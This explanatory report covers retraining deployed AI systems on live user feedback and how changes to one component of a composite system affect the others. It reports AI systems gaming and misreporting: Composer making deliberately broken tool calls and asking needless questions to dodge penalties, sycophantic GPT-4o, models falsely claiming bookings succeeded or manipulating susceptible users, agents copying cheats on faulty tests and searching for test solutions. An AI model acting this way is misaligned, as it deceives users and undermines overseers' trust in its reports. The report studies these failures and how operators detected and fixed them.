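Jackson and colleagues report that live training improved Composer 1.5 in an A/B test. The measure of edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. The first two gains are small, and Cursor published them without margins of error. They also reflect the kind of user reaction the model was trained to improve, so they are better evidence that the training worked as intended than that the code improved.

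The same training exposed two loopholes. Composer edits files and runs commands through tool calls, which fail if written incorrectly. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls, so Composer learned to avoid the negative reward by producing a broken call on tasks where it was likely to fail.

The arithmetic is similar to Tab's. Suppose a successful attempt earns 1 and a failed one earns −1. If the chance of success is *p*, an honest attempt earns 2p − 1 on average, which is negative when *p* is below 50%. Discarding an example has roughly the same effect as giving it zero reward, so on hard tasks the model does better by making a broken call than by making an honest attempt. Cursor closed this loophole by counting broken calls as failures. It had deliberately given Tab zero reward for doing nothing, because a developer loses little when no suggestion appears, whereas a Composer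 user who has asked for a change still needs it.

The other loophole was asking clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, so it could avoid a penalty for risky code by asking a question instead of writing any. Some questions are useful, but because of a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to ask never reversed. The share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

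Composer asked too many questions, while Meta's assistant asked too few when trained on heart reactions. Neither reward measured whether the user's request was unclear.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

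OpenAI found that each change looked beneficial when tested separately. Its early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose, for example, that the main reward deducts 1 point from a flattering answer and each of three changes adds 0.4 points. A flattering answer would still score 0.6 points below a plain one with any single change, but 0.2 points above it with all three, so training would begin to favour flattery.

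The tests before launch missed the problem. Offline evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy, even though, as Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* points out, OpenAI's own rules for model behaviour already included the instruction "don't be sycophantic". In the A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and launched it.

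Accounts differ on how clear the internal warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The Decoder, summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that the team responsible for the model's tone judged the candidate, known internally as "HH", too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. According to the same report, HH had won the A/B tests because its users came back more often.

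The release and reversal took less than a week. OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April, completed it the next day and monitored usage and feedback over the weekend. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It then made the emergency prompt change and rollback described earlier, finishing on about Tuesday 29 April.

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception and unreliability, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B test results are good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates. Blocking a launch over behaviour problems depends on tests that can detect them.

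A test for sycophancy has to do more than count how often a model agrees with users, because users are often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a test called SycoDrift, which labels each user's claim for validity, stakes and how open the question is. The grader can then distinguish reasonable agreement from agreement with a claim that needed correcting.

### How a small bonus for agreement can grow

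Operators usually limit how far reinforcement learning can move a model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses a standard way to do this in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which training maximises the reward minus a penalty for departing from a fixed reference model. Let β be the strength of the penalty, and suppose that answers agreeing with a user's false belief score Δ more than other answers. At the optimum, training multiplies the odds of such an answer by e^(Δ/β).

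If Δ equals β, the odds rise by a factor of about 2.7. A model that agreed with false beliefs 10% of the time would then do so 23% of the time. The effect of later rounds depends on the reference model. If the operator always measures the penalty from the original model, agreement stays at 23% as long as the bonus doesn't change. If each round uses the latest version as its reference, the odds rise by the same factor again, and agreement reaches 69% after three rounds and 94% after five.

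This calculation is simplified, but it fits the experiments by Roe and colleagues, in which traits grew under repeated preference learning and restarting from the original model almost eliminated the growth. Limiting the size of each update does not by itself limit the total change. An operator who ships several updates a day could keep each one within the limit and still change the model a great deal in a month.

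Feedback may not be the only cause of sycophancy. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that language models also shift their answers towards positions attributed to sources other than the user, especially sources presented as more reliable. Models' agreement with a user's factual mistakes may therefore be part of a general tendency to trust information in the prompt. If so, removing thumbs-up data from training would reduce the pressure to agree but not eliminate it.

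### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues accept that training on live users gives a model more to exploit, because any step from collecting data to calculating the reward can have a loophole. But they argue that cheating is also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats simply gets a higher score. Real users are trying to get something done and will object if it fails, so each attempted hack helps alert developers to a flaw.

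*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a video recommender, similarly claims that user feedback directly reflects real preferences and so reduces the risk of reward hacking. In its A/B test, training on user feedback raised watch time by 0.610%, compared with 0.537% for training on a reward model. But watch time is itself a user reaction, so the test shows that training on reactions is slightly better at increasing them and doesn't establish whether viewers were better served.

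The argument works only if users can see the outcome and the reward captures what they want. Cursor itself states the second condition, and both of Composer's loopholes arose because that condition failed. Broken tool calls may well have annoyed users, but Cursor was discarding those examples, so the annoyance could not affect the reward. Cursor found the needless questions by monitoring the edit rate, not through complaints.

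Cheating in simulations is sometimes caught, too. Robinson (2026) says in *Recursive Model Improvement* that Cursor's team found models searching a project's version history for the solution to a test problem, or looking online for copies of public tests. The team then hid the history and restricted internet access during those tests.

An earlier experiment examined the other condition, that users can see the outcome. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the user asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

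The team used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to discourage people from booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter worked better on other tasks. Mixing in standard safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data.

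On the support platform, a customer could likewise give a thumbs-up to a false promise that a refund is on its way, and a company that retrains weekly might train on that rating before the customer learns that the promise was false.

Cursor's argument is stronger for coding, since developers can read and run what the model writes. But they usually react within an hour, while a security flaw may go unnoticed for months. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as Composer takes on longer tasks, because users will judge a finished result. Clearer feedback will help only with faults that are visible in that result.

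The GPT-4o episode partly supports the argument. Two days of full-scale use revealed a problem that OpenAI's tests had missed. But users in the A/B test had seen the same behaviour and responded well to it, so exposure to real users was not enough to reveal the problem. OpenAI also had to look beyond the metrics it had used to approve the launch.

### When only a few users are susceptible

Williams and colleagues also tested what happens when most users give sensible feedback. In therapy conversations, simulated users described temptations such as drug use. A minority, whose descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, gave good ratings when the model encouraged them to give in. Even when only 2% of users were in this minority, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The model did not need to be told outright that these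 users were gullible.

Such targeting is hard to detect from averages. If approval among the susceptible 2% of users rose from 50% to 90%, overall approval would rise by only 0.8 percentage points, which would look like a modest improvement. Someone who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none from the affected group. In the experiment, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as the original on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

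These results are from 2024 and involve small models and simulated users whose feedback the team had designed to be exploitable. The paper warned that harmful behaviour might emerge from ordinary feedback training, and evidence from live products followed in 2025. Meta's test with hearts produced a reward hack among real users, and OpenAI concluded that thumbs-up data had probably contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy. Neither account documents targeting of a susceptible minority, so the evidence for that part of the finding is still only experimental. OpenAI did observe that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, and memory gives a model the information it needs to treat users differently.

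### Is engagement a benefit?

Even if an operator closed every loophole and engagement still rose, whether users were better off would depend on what the product is for. People chat with Meta's characters largely for entertainment, and if they keep returning by choice, they presumably get something from it. Over the same rounds, violations of a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8, and needless refusals in conversations with real users fell from over 20% to under 5% by version 15. However, annotators had labelled such failures directly, so these gains don't show that rewarding engagement improves a model in other respects.

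On the support platform, the same signal could mean the opposite, because a customer who writes again within ten minutes probably still has a problem. If the company rewarded continued conversation, the worker could raise its score by leaving part of each request unresolved. If it rewarded short conversations, the worker could raise its score by making customers give up.

Longer-term signals may also reward sycophancy. In its first statement about GPT-4o, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Return visits are a longer-term signal than a thumbs-up, but if The Decoder's summary is right, the sycophantic version did better on that measure too. People may return to a product because it helps them, because it flatters them or because they have come to depend on it.

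*Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) argues that preference labels that reward affirmation teach models to confuse emotional support with endorsement of the user's beliefs. It cites reports of people whose delusions deepened as a chatbot kept affirming them. The April update cannot explain all such cases. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a New York Times investigation reprinted in The Star, dates one of the first signs to March 2025, when OpenAI's leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who felt ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had.

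For some products, an operator can check engagement against a separate outcome. The support company can see whether the refund arrived and whether the customer had to write again about the same order. A companion chatbot has no equivalent payment record, but its operator could randomly assign users to different versions and ask them months later about their sleep, mood and friendships. Meta's week-long tests are too short for that, and an operator releasing versions as often as Cursor could replace the tested ones hundreds of times before users answered.

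## How a change in one component affects the others

When an operator updates only one model in a composite system, the others may still perform differently afterwards. They receive different inputs from the updated model, and they later train on conversations it helped shape.

Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) described such dependencies from their experience at Google in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. The most basic is entanglement, which they sum up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A model learns how much weight to give each of its inputs, so a change in one can change the best use of all the others. Suppose the support platform's judge uses the router's confidence score and the customer's last message to decide which conversations become training data. If retraining raises all the router's scores, the judge will accept more conversations, even though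 the worker's replies are no better. This happens even if the old scores were too low and the new ones are right, because the company trained the judge on the old ones.

A correction cascade begins when engineers leave a model's mistakes in place and train a second, smaller model to fix them. Suppose the worker gives refund dates that are two days too early, and the company adds a model that moves every date two days later. If the next retraining corrects the worker's error, customers will get dates that are two days too late. After a few more corrections, say for bank holidays and foreign banks, the company may reach what Sculley and colleagues call an improvement deadlock, in which making any one component more accurate makes the whole system worse. They recommend teaching the original model the special cases, or accepting the extra work of a separate model.

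Some dependencies don't appear on the company's diagrams. An undeclared consumer is a system that uses a model's output without the model's owners knowing. For example, one of the shops might read the router's category labels from a shared log to plan its staffing. If a new router starts filing exchanges under refunds, that shop will put too few people on exchanges, and the platform's engineers will have no reason to suspect the router. Restricting access to the router's output can prevent such undeclared use.

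In a hidden feedback loop, two systems influence each other through the outside world. Sculley and colleagues give the example of a web page on which one system picks the products and another picks the reviews, so improving one changes what people click on in the other. On the support platform, the second system might be a shop's help page. As its search improves, customers with easy questions stop writing in, and the worker's resolution rate falls although the worker is no worse. If the shop also builds its help articles from the worker's past replies, the worker affects the help page too.

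### When a better component makes the system worse

Sculley and colleagues reported engineering experience and ran no experiments. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) tested the idea in *Fixes That Fail* on a vision system of the kind a self-driving car might use. They define a self-defeating improvement as an update that makes one model better at its own task but makes a model that depends on it worse, even after engineers retrain the dependent model on the new outputs. Retraining rules out the explanation that the dependent model hadn't adapted yet.

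In their system, one model compares the images from two cameras and estimates disparity, which is how far an object shifts between the left image and the right. Nearer objects shift more. Two other models use these estimates to detect cars and pedestrians. The team replaced a disparity model trained to minimise errors in distance with one trained to minimise errors in disparity, which cut the average disparity error from 1.28 to 1.21. They then retrained two kinds of detector. The scores below are average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more objects and raises fewer false alarms.

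| Target | Detector | Old disparity model | New disparity model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Point-RCNN | 39.9 | 38.8 |
| Cars | Frustum PointNet | 33.6 | 32.8 |
| Pedestrians, training at all distances | Point-RCNN | 34.4 | 27.6 |
| Pedestrians, training at all distances | Frustum PointNet | 43.0 | 43.1 |
| Pedestrians, training within 20 metres | Point-RCNN | 30.5 | 34.2 |
| Pedestrians, training within 20 metres | Frustum PointNet | 44.1 | 46.1 |

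Car detection got worse even though the new model was more accurate on average. The model had improved within 20 metres but was less accurate beyond that, where most cars are.

The pedestrian result has a different cause. The test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new estimates were better. But the detectors had also trained on distant pedestrians, whose outlines had become noisier, and this probably made it harder to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When the team left distant pedestrians out of the training data, the new disparity model helped both detectors, though Point-RCNN only got back to about where it had started. Apart from Point-RCNN's seven-point drop, the losses in the table are around one point, so the experiment shows that self-defeating improvements occur but gives little evidence of how large they usually are.

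Because the causes differ, the car detector needs a disparity model with a different objective, while the pedestrian detector needs different training data. A company that saw only the falling scores could not tell which repair to make.

A component can also lose its value by becoming more like the others. Suppose the support platform asks three models whether a customer qualifies for a refund and takes the majority answer. If each model is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. Suppose the company then retrains all three on the same logs, after which each is right 85% of the time but they all make the same mistakes. The majority is now right only 85% of the time, so the system has become less accurate even though every model has improved. Retraining the step that combines the answers would not help, because the second and third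 answers add no information to the first.

### Gains that do not add up

Similar interactions occur in systems built from language models. Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, studied systems that search a document collection before answering a question. They varied eight stages, such as document splitting and question rewriting, and measured how well the system ranked the relevant documents. The three most helpful changes were adding a model that re-sorts the search results, switching off a rule that favoured variety, and labelling each passage with information about its source document. The separate gains from these changes add up to 46.6%, but a system with all three improved by only 17.2%.

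Across 17 combinations, the actual gain fell short of the prediction by 7% to 72%, with a median of 41%. This is likely because re-sorting the results already removes some of the poor matches that switching off the variety rule would have removed. Gains in faithfulness (whether the answer sticks to the retrieved documents) added up almost as predicted, so a team that tracks only one measure may misjudge how well its components work together.

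Levy and colleagues also found that the best combination of components depends on the size of the collection. The combination that led with about 5,000 documents was 13.7% behind at 200,000. On a platform where users keep adding documents, a good combination could therefore become a poor one even if no component changes.

The combined system in that study was still better than the one it started from. In *More Is Not Always Better* (2026), adding components made the system worse. The paper tested every combination of five optional components in an agent built on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, using questions that require facts from several documents. The agent with only tool use scored 0.233 on average, while the agent with all five components scored 0.177. The tool-only agent did better in eight of ten repeats. The extra components might do less harm in an agent built on a larger model.

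Retraining adds the risk that a bad combination of changes persists. *MedForge-RSI* (2026) describes a detector of faked medical images that revises itself in rounds after deployment. In the tenth round of one run, it adopted seven changes at once, each of which had passed as safe on its own. The detector had previously been better at recognising fakes than real images, but it now recognised 94% of real images and only 72% of fakes. Ten further rounds did not restore the earlier balance. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update also combined changes that had looked good individually.

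Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since seven changes give 21 pairs and 128 combinations. Darbari and colleagues propose a narrower check called non-interference. Before releasing a new worker, for example, the company would run the worker's evaluation once with the old router and once with the new one, and hold the release if the scores differ by more than a set tolerance. They mention an unpublished deployment in which a stricter release rule for one training stream lowered the system's quality score from 2.78 to 2.60 on 500 test prompts. They withhold the details, so the figures are hard to interpret.

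Separate monitors for each component may not reveal the cause of a failure. Darbari and colleagues prove this with a simple example. Suppose the router and the judge each have an alarm. One fault sets off both alarms in half of all weeks and neither in the other half. Another sets off only the router's alarm in half of all weeks and only the judge's in the other half. Each alarm rings half the time under either fault, so an engineer can tell the faults apart only by comparing the two records to see whether the alarms ring in the same weeks.

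### Two models that are stable only apart

Interactions between components can also decide whether retraining settles. Hardt gives a general form of the one-model recursion, in which a matrix takes the place of the single feedback strength:

hₜ₊₁ = s + B hₜ

Here *h* is a list of predictions, *s* is the part that does not depend on the deployed model, and *B* measures how strongly each current prediction affects each future one. Retraining converges from every starting point exactly when the spectral radius of *B*, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below 1. Hardt analyses a single predictor. The example below applies the result to two models as an illustration, using invented numbers.

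Let *x* be the router's error and *y* the worker's, each measured from the point where both models would stay put. Suppose each model passes on 0.5 of its own error and 0.6 of the other's:

xₜ₊₁ = 0.5xₜ + 0.6yₜ

yₜ₊₁ = 0.6xₜ + 0.5yₜ

Either model would be stable if the other's error were held at zero. Its own error would halve every week and fall below 1% of its starting value in seven weeks. But when the company retrains both, adding the two equations shows that the total error is multiplied by 1.1 each week. Subtracting them shows that the difference is multiplied by −0.1, so it soon becomes negligible. Unless the two errors exactly cancel at the start, they become nearly equal and grow by about 10% a week.

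| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router's error | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 1.07 | 3.36 |
| Worker's error | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 1.07 | 3.36 |

In the first round, the router's error halves, just as it would if it were the only model being trained. By round eight, the router's error is larger than at the start, and the worker, which began with no error, has an equally large error. An engineer who checked only the router after the first round would think the retraining had worked.

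Retraining the models in turn does not help. If the company retrains the router first, the worker learns from the updated router, and the worker's new error is 0.6(0.5x + 0.6y) + 0.5y = 0.3x + 0.86y. The largest eigenvalue of the full cycle is about 1.14, so the errors grow by about 14% per cycle. Retraining each model until its error settles makes each cycle worse. The router's error settles at 1.2 times the worker's, and the worker's error then settles at 1.2 times the router's, which is 44% higher than the worker's error at the start of the cycle. Freezing the worker permanently would stop the growth, but the router's error would still settle at 1.2 times the worker's frozen error.

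When each model keeps 0.5 of its own error and the two models' influences on each other are positive, the pair is stable only if the product of those influences is below 0.25. The company can therefore stop the errors from growing by weakening just one influence. If the worker's error still passes to the router at 0.6, reducing the router's influence on the worker from 0.6 to 0.4 is enough. The company could instead weaken the worker's influence on the router by training the router on whether refunds arrived rather than on how the worker's replies scored.

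The strengths in the example may be unrealistically high. In the routing experiment by Gao and colleagues, only 0.066 of a change in the router carried over to the next version. If two models each had that value, the errors would grow only if the product of the cross-influences exceeded about 0.87, compared with 0.25 in the example. But the experiment trained only one model, so it can't be used to estimate cross-influence.

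### Training components towards a shared goal

Many of these problems arise because each component is trained to raise its own score. An alternative is to score each component by the system's final result, but that requires many compute-intensive runs of the whole system. *Optimas* describes a compromise in which each component has a local reward, a learned score for its own output, that the method keeps adjusting to agree with the final result.

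To assign credit to the router, for example, the method runs the system up to the router and samples two choices. It then runs the rest of the system several times from each choice and averages the final scores. The choice with the higher average is marked as preferred, and a reward model learns from many such pairs which choices tend to help. The operator can then improve the router against this local reward with few runs of the full system, using reinforcement learning to update a model's weights or trying variants of a prompt and keeping the best.

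The operator keeps a change only if it raises the final score on a small validation set. Each change alters what the other components receive or what happens to their output, so the method then updates the local rewards with a new batch of pairs.

| Task and measure | Before optimisation | Best other optimiser | *Optimas* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product recommendation, accuracy | 21.2 | 21.9 | 24.2 |
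| Medical questions, accuracy | 57.5 | 67.9 | 69.1 |
| Biomedical search, rank of first correct result | 40.7 | 41.4 | 50.5 |
| Multi-step questions, word overlap with the answer | 33.8 | 44.9 | 50.5 |
| Code generation, pass rate | 36.7 | 35.7 | 38.9 |

The paper reports an average gain of 11.92% over the best alternative, but for product recommendation and code generation it does not use the highest alternative score in its own results. Using the highest score for every task lowers the average to about 10.6%.

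*Optimas* was the only method tested that improved all five systems. DSPy, a widely used tool for optimising prompts, raised the score on multi-step questions from 33.8 to 44.9 but lowered the score on product recommendation from 21.2 to 18.2.

GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, judged components' outputs much less accurately than the learned local rewards did. Given 20 examples, it scored the more useful of two outputs higher 49.5% of the time, no better than chance, compared with 78.0% for the local rewards. If this holds more widely, a company that asks a language model to grade its router's choices will learn little about which choices help customers. Airbnb got this information by asking support staff to assess the retrieved documents separately from the replies.

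Any flaw in the final score also carries over to the local rewards. On the multi-step questions, the local reward came to give short answers higher scores, because the final measure penalises extra words. If the support company used thumbs-up ratings as the final score, the method would train every component to earn them.

The method also does not guarantee the best overall system. Under its assumptions, it reaches a point where changing any single component would not help, but changing two together might. The experiments used fixed data sets. In a live product, customers' questions would change along with the components, and the local rewards would have to be updated to account for both.

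### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model trained on another model's output can pick up traits that nobody meant to teach it. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. As Nief, Fu and colleagues recount in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the experimenters instructed a "teacher" model to love cats, for instance, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any output containing anything but numbers and trained a "student" model on the rest. The student became more likely to name the cat when asked for its favourite animal.

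Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when teacher and student came from the same base model. A company that fine-tunes its router, worker and judge from one base model would meet this condition whenever it trained one of them on text written by another.

*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) extends the effect from favourite animals to cheating at chess. The researchers altered a Qwen model's internal activity so that it cheated in a chess environment where cheating is the only way to win, then trained student models on 100,000 number sequences it generated. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students whose teachers did not have the cheating habit.

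These students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token, which contain far more information than the text alone. A product's logs usually contain only the text. In an experiment closer to that case, the team taught a model to count letters and trained a student on its written answers to 11,000 unrelated instructions, after removing any that mentioned counting or spelling. The student's accuracy rose from 27.3% to 44.1%, and to 59.8% when the team trained only certain layers of both models. The same kind of training did not improve the accuracy of a student from a different model family.

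Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is fragile. It depended on the size of the adapter used for fine-tuning and disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights. It also depended on the prompt. One student model named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt, close to the original model's 8.9%.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, contradict part of this. They found transfer in a small model after training all its weights, and much weaker transfer between models that did not share a starting point. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than any student in the control group, with a median rise of 35.3 percentage points among them. When the models differed in both their initial weights and the order of their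 training data, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between two larger models, OLMo and Qwen.

The effect's fragility gives a composite product only limited protection, because companies often fine-tune with adapters and tend to use the same system prompt in training and deployment, and the effect is strongest under these conditions. Filtering the text for unwanted content would not stop the effect, because the text contains none. Building components on different base models would probably prevent most of it. However, Dubiński and colleagues caution that nobody has established how much the effect matters in real training, where datasets are larger and more varied.

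### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also copy each other's behaviour during a task, without any training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which AI agents worked on programming problems where one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions told the agents not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it tailored its code to pass the faulty test.

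In Vaid's experiment, agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that listed each teammate's previous submission and marked it "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests. Of the agents whose file contained an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose file contained only honest work.

Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, but the effect also appeared in the other OpenAI models and the two open models that Vaid tested. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When the file contained an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

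Team members could introduce the first cheat themselves, without the experimenter. In the first round, when the shared file was still empty, 33% of them cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Thirty of 68 single agents cheated when the instructions included that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty file and instructions without it.

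Catching cheats only partly prevented further cheating. When the file included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then read the file still cheated. A rejected cheat is still an example of working code, which honest solutions could not provide.

Timing mattered more. After a teammate warned the team about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat appeared in the file unlabeled, compared with 82% if it appeared as accepted.

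Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could read the work of six neighbours. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When the same networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

The models' weights never changed in these experiments, so the cheating depended on what each agent had in its context. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem with an empty file, compared with 32% of agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were much closer, at 39% and 32%.

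Cheating learned this way would enter the model's weights only if an operator trained on the transcripts. A company that selects coding transcripts for training by whether the tests pass could easily include ones that cheat. When a problem has a faulty test that every honest solution fails, every transcript that passes contains a cheat. Vaid leaves open whether training on these transcripts would cause lasting misbehaviour. If it did, starting a new conversation would no longer clear the habit, and every agent running the new version would have it from the start. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

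## Models, workflows and ratings supplied by users

When outsiders supply parts of a system, the operator no longer controls how they build those parts or which customers the parts suit. On the support platform, the shops already write the workflows. Suppose they can also upload adapters they trained on their own past conversations. The company then trains its shared models on the output of these workflows and adapters.

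The company has good reasons to accept such contributions. The shops deal with requests its engineers would never think of, a pharmacy knows the rules on returned medicines better than the engineers do, and each contributor bears part of the cost. Contributing has also become easier. *Model Merging* (2026) describes how users can combine several fine-tuned models on an ordinary computer by choosing how much weight each one gets. It reports that roughly 30% of the models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a public repository of AI models, are merged models.

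### A shared model built from contributions

Don-Yehiya, Venezian and colleagues (2022), in *ColD Fusion*, designed a loop in which many people improve one model without sharing their data. Each round has four steps:

1. A central repository publishes a base model.
2. Each contributor downloads it and fine-tunes a copy on their own data, for their own purposes.
3. The contributors upload the weights of their copies and keep the data.
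4. The repository averages the copies, weight by weight, and publishes the average as the next base model.

In round *t*, contributors fine-tune copies of the base model θₜ, and contributor *c* returns θₜᶜ. The repository averages the *n* returned models to make the next base model, θₜ₊₁ = (1/n) Σ θₜᶜ. If one weight starts at 10 and three contributors return 13, 11 and 9, its next value is 11. The repository does no training itself. Averaging probably works because all the copies start from the same weights, and the next round of fine-tuning can repair some of the damage caused by averaging.

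The team tested the method on RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019. In each of 30 rounds, they drew eight datasets, each representing one contributor. To measure progress, they fine-tuned the shared model separately on each of 35 datasets and averaged the accuracy. The shared model beat the original RoBERTa by up to 2.33 points. A model trained on all the datasets together gained 1.62 points, and a single round of averaging gained 0.92. The shared model was better on 75% of the datasets and lost at most 1.73 points on any.

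The shared model would also have benefited people who had contributed nothing. It did about as well on datasets the team had kept out of the rounds as on the others. With only 100 training examples from each of these held-out datasets, it beat RoBERTa by 6.73 points after 20 rounds. However, performance on the held-out datasets levelled off around the tenth round and then fell slightly, possibly because the pool of contributed datasets was too small.

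These contributors were simulated and honest, and their data came from fixed collections, so the shared model could influence later rounds only through its weights. On the support platform, the shops' new conversations would also contain the shared worker's replies, which would add a second route for feedback. Averaging limits each of eight contributors to an eighth of the change only if their copies have moved by similar amounts. Don-Yehiya and colleagues acknowledge that a real platform would need a way to catch faulty or malicious uploads, and suggest regular tests and a check for unusually large changes.

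### Recycling public adapters

Real contributions are messier than simulated ones. In *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*, Liu, Je and colleagues (2026) collected 958 adapters that users had uploaded to Hugging Face for the same version of Llama 3.1 8B. They tried to use these adapters to improve the model on 62 tasks, with 100 examples of each. Their own method picked the 30 adapters that scored best on the examples, then used the same examples to tune how much each adapter contributed.

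| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama without any adapter | 46.7% |
| Plain average of 30 randomly chosen adapters | 49.6% |
| 30 selected adapters with tuned weights | 65.2% |
| One new adapter trained on the 100 examples | 65.7% |
| New adapter merged with 30 selected adapters | 67.5% |
| New adapter merged with 30 adapters of random numbers | 67.2% |

Merging users' adapters works much better than leaving the model untouched, but anyone with enough examples to tune the merge could have trained a new adapter that did equally well. Adding the users' adapters to the new one gained 1.8 points, and adding adapters filled with random numbers gained almost as much. The small gain therefore seems to come almost entirely from merging itself, which may reduce overfitting, rather than from the contributors' knowledge.

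Contributed knowledge did help when it was closely related to the task. Adapters the team had trained on the other 61 tasks were more useful than the public ones, but the advantage disappeared as the team removed the most relevant of them. *Collaborative and Efficient Fine-tuning* (2026) similarly reports the largest gains when contributors' tasks are highly related. This weakens the argument from coverage, because a pool of a thousand contributions covers the subjects contributors care about, and a company that needs help with customs refunds may find nothing relevant in it.

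### Adding experts without averaging them

An operator can also keep contributions separate and choose among them for each request. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) did this inside a single language model with a mixture-of-experts design. In this design, some layers contain several small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token.

Each data owner starts with the same public model, freezes it, and trains one new expert alongside the public one. Because every expert learns to work with the same frozen model, experts from different owners can work together without having trained together. The router stores one list of numbers for each expert, initially calculated from samples of the owner's documents. Adding or removing an expert means adding or deleting its network and its list.

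Adding seven experts raised the average score across 31 tasks from 42.4 to 52.4, compared with 47.6 for the best rival method of combining separately trained models. In a smaller test with three added experts, the average fell from 46.7 to 38.8 when the experts were not trained alongside the frozen model. The experts were much weaker alone. The code expert, for instance, averaged 30.7 in the larger test, well below the public model. These results support the case for specialist knowledge better than the adapter study does, though the researchers assembled the seven datasets themselves, and each contributor had to train on 50 billion tokens, far more than most organizations could manage.

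A platform with many whole models or workflows needs a router that keeps up as new ones are added. In *Continual Model Routing in Evolving Model Hubs*, Bell, Carfi and colleagues (2026) simulated this growth with more than 2,000 models that arrived in four batches. They trained a router on questions paired with suitable models and measured how often it chose a model from the right subject area.

A router trained only on each new batch averaged 64.3% accuracy, largely because it forgot the earlier models. Replaying 10% of the old examples raised this to 75.9%. The team's method, which also limits how far the representations of old models can drift, reached 80.7% with the same amount of replay. Retraining that router from scratch on all the data reached 85.7% but took nearly twice as much computation. When 10% of the training labels were wrong, the accuracy of the team's method fell from 80.7%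 to 72.1%.

It also could not use a new model until it had examples of questions suited to that model. A new workflow on the support platform would have the same problem, because it has no conversations until the router sends it one.

### How an early lead grows

Established workflows can diverge in a similar way. Suppose two shops submit equally good refund workflows, A and B. By chance, the router sends 52% of the first week's 1,000 refund requests to A. If a coin toss decided each request, a split at least this uneven would occur about one week in five. The company improves each workflow with its own conversations, so A improves slightly more, and the retrained router is then more likely to choose A.

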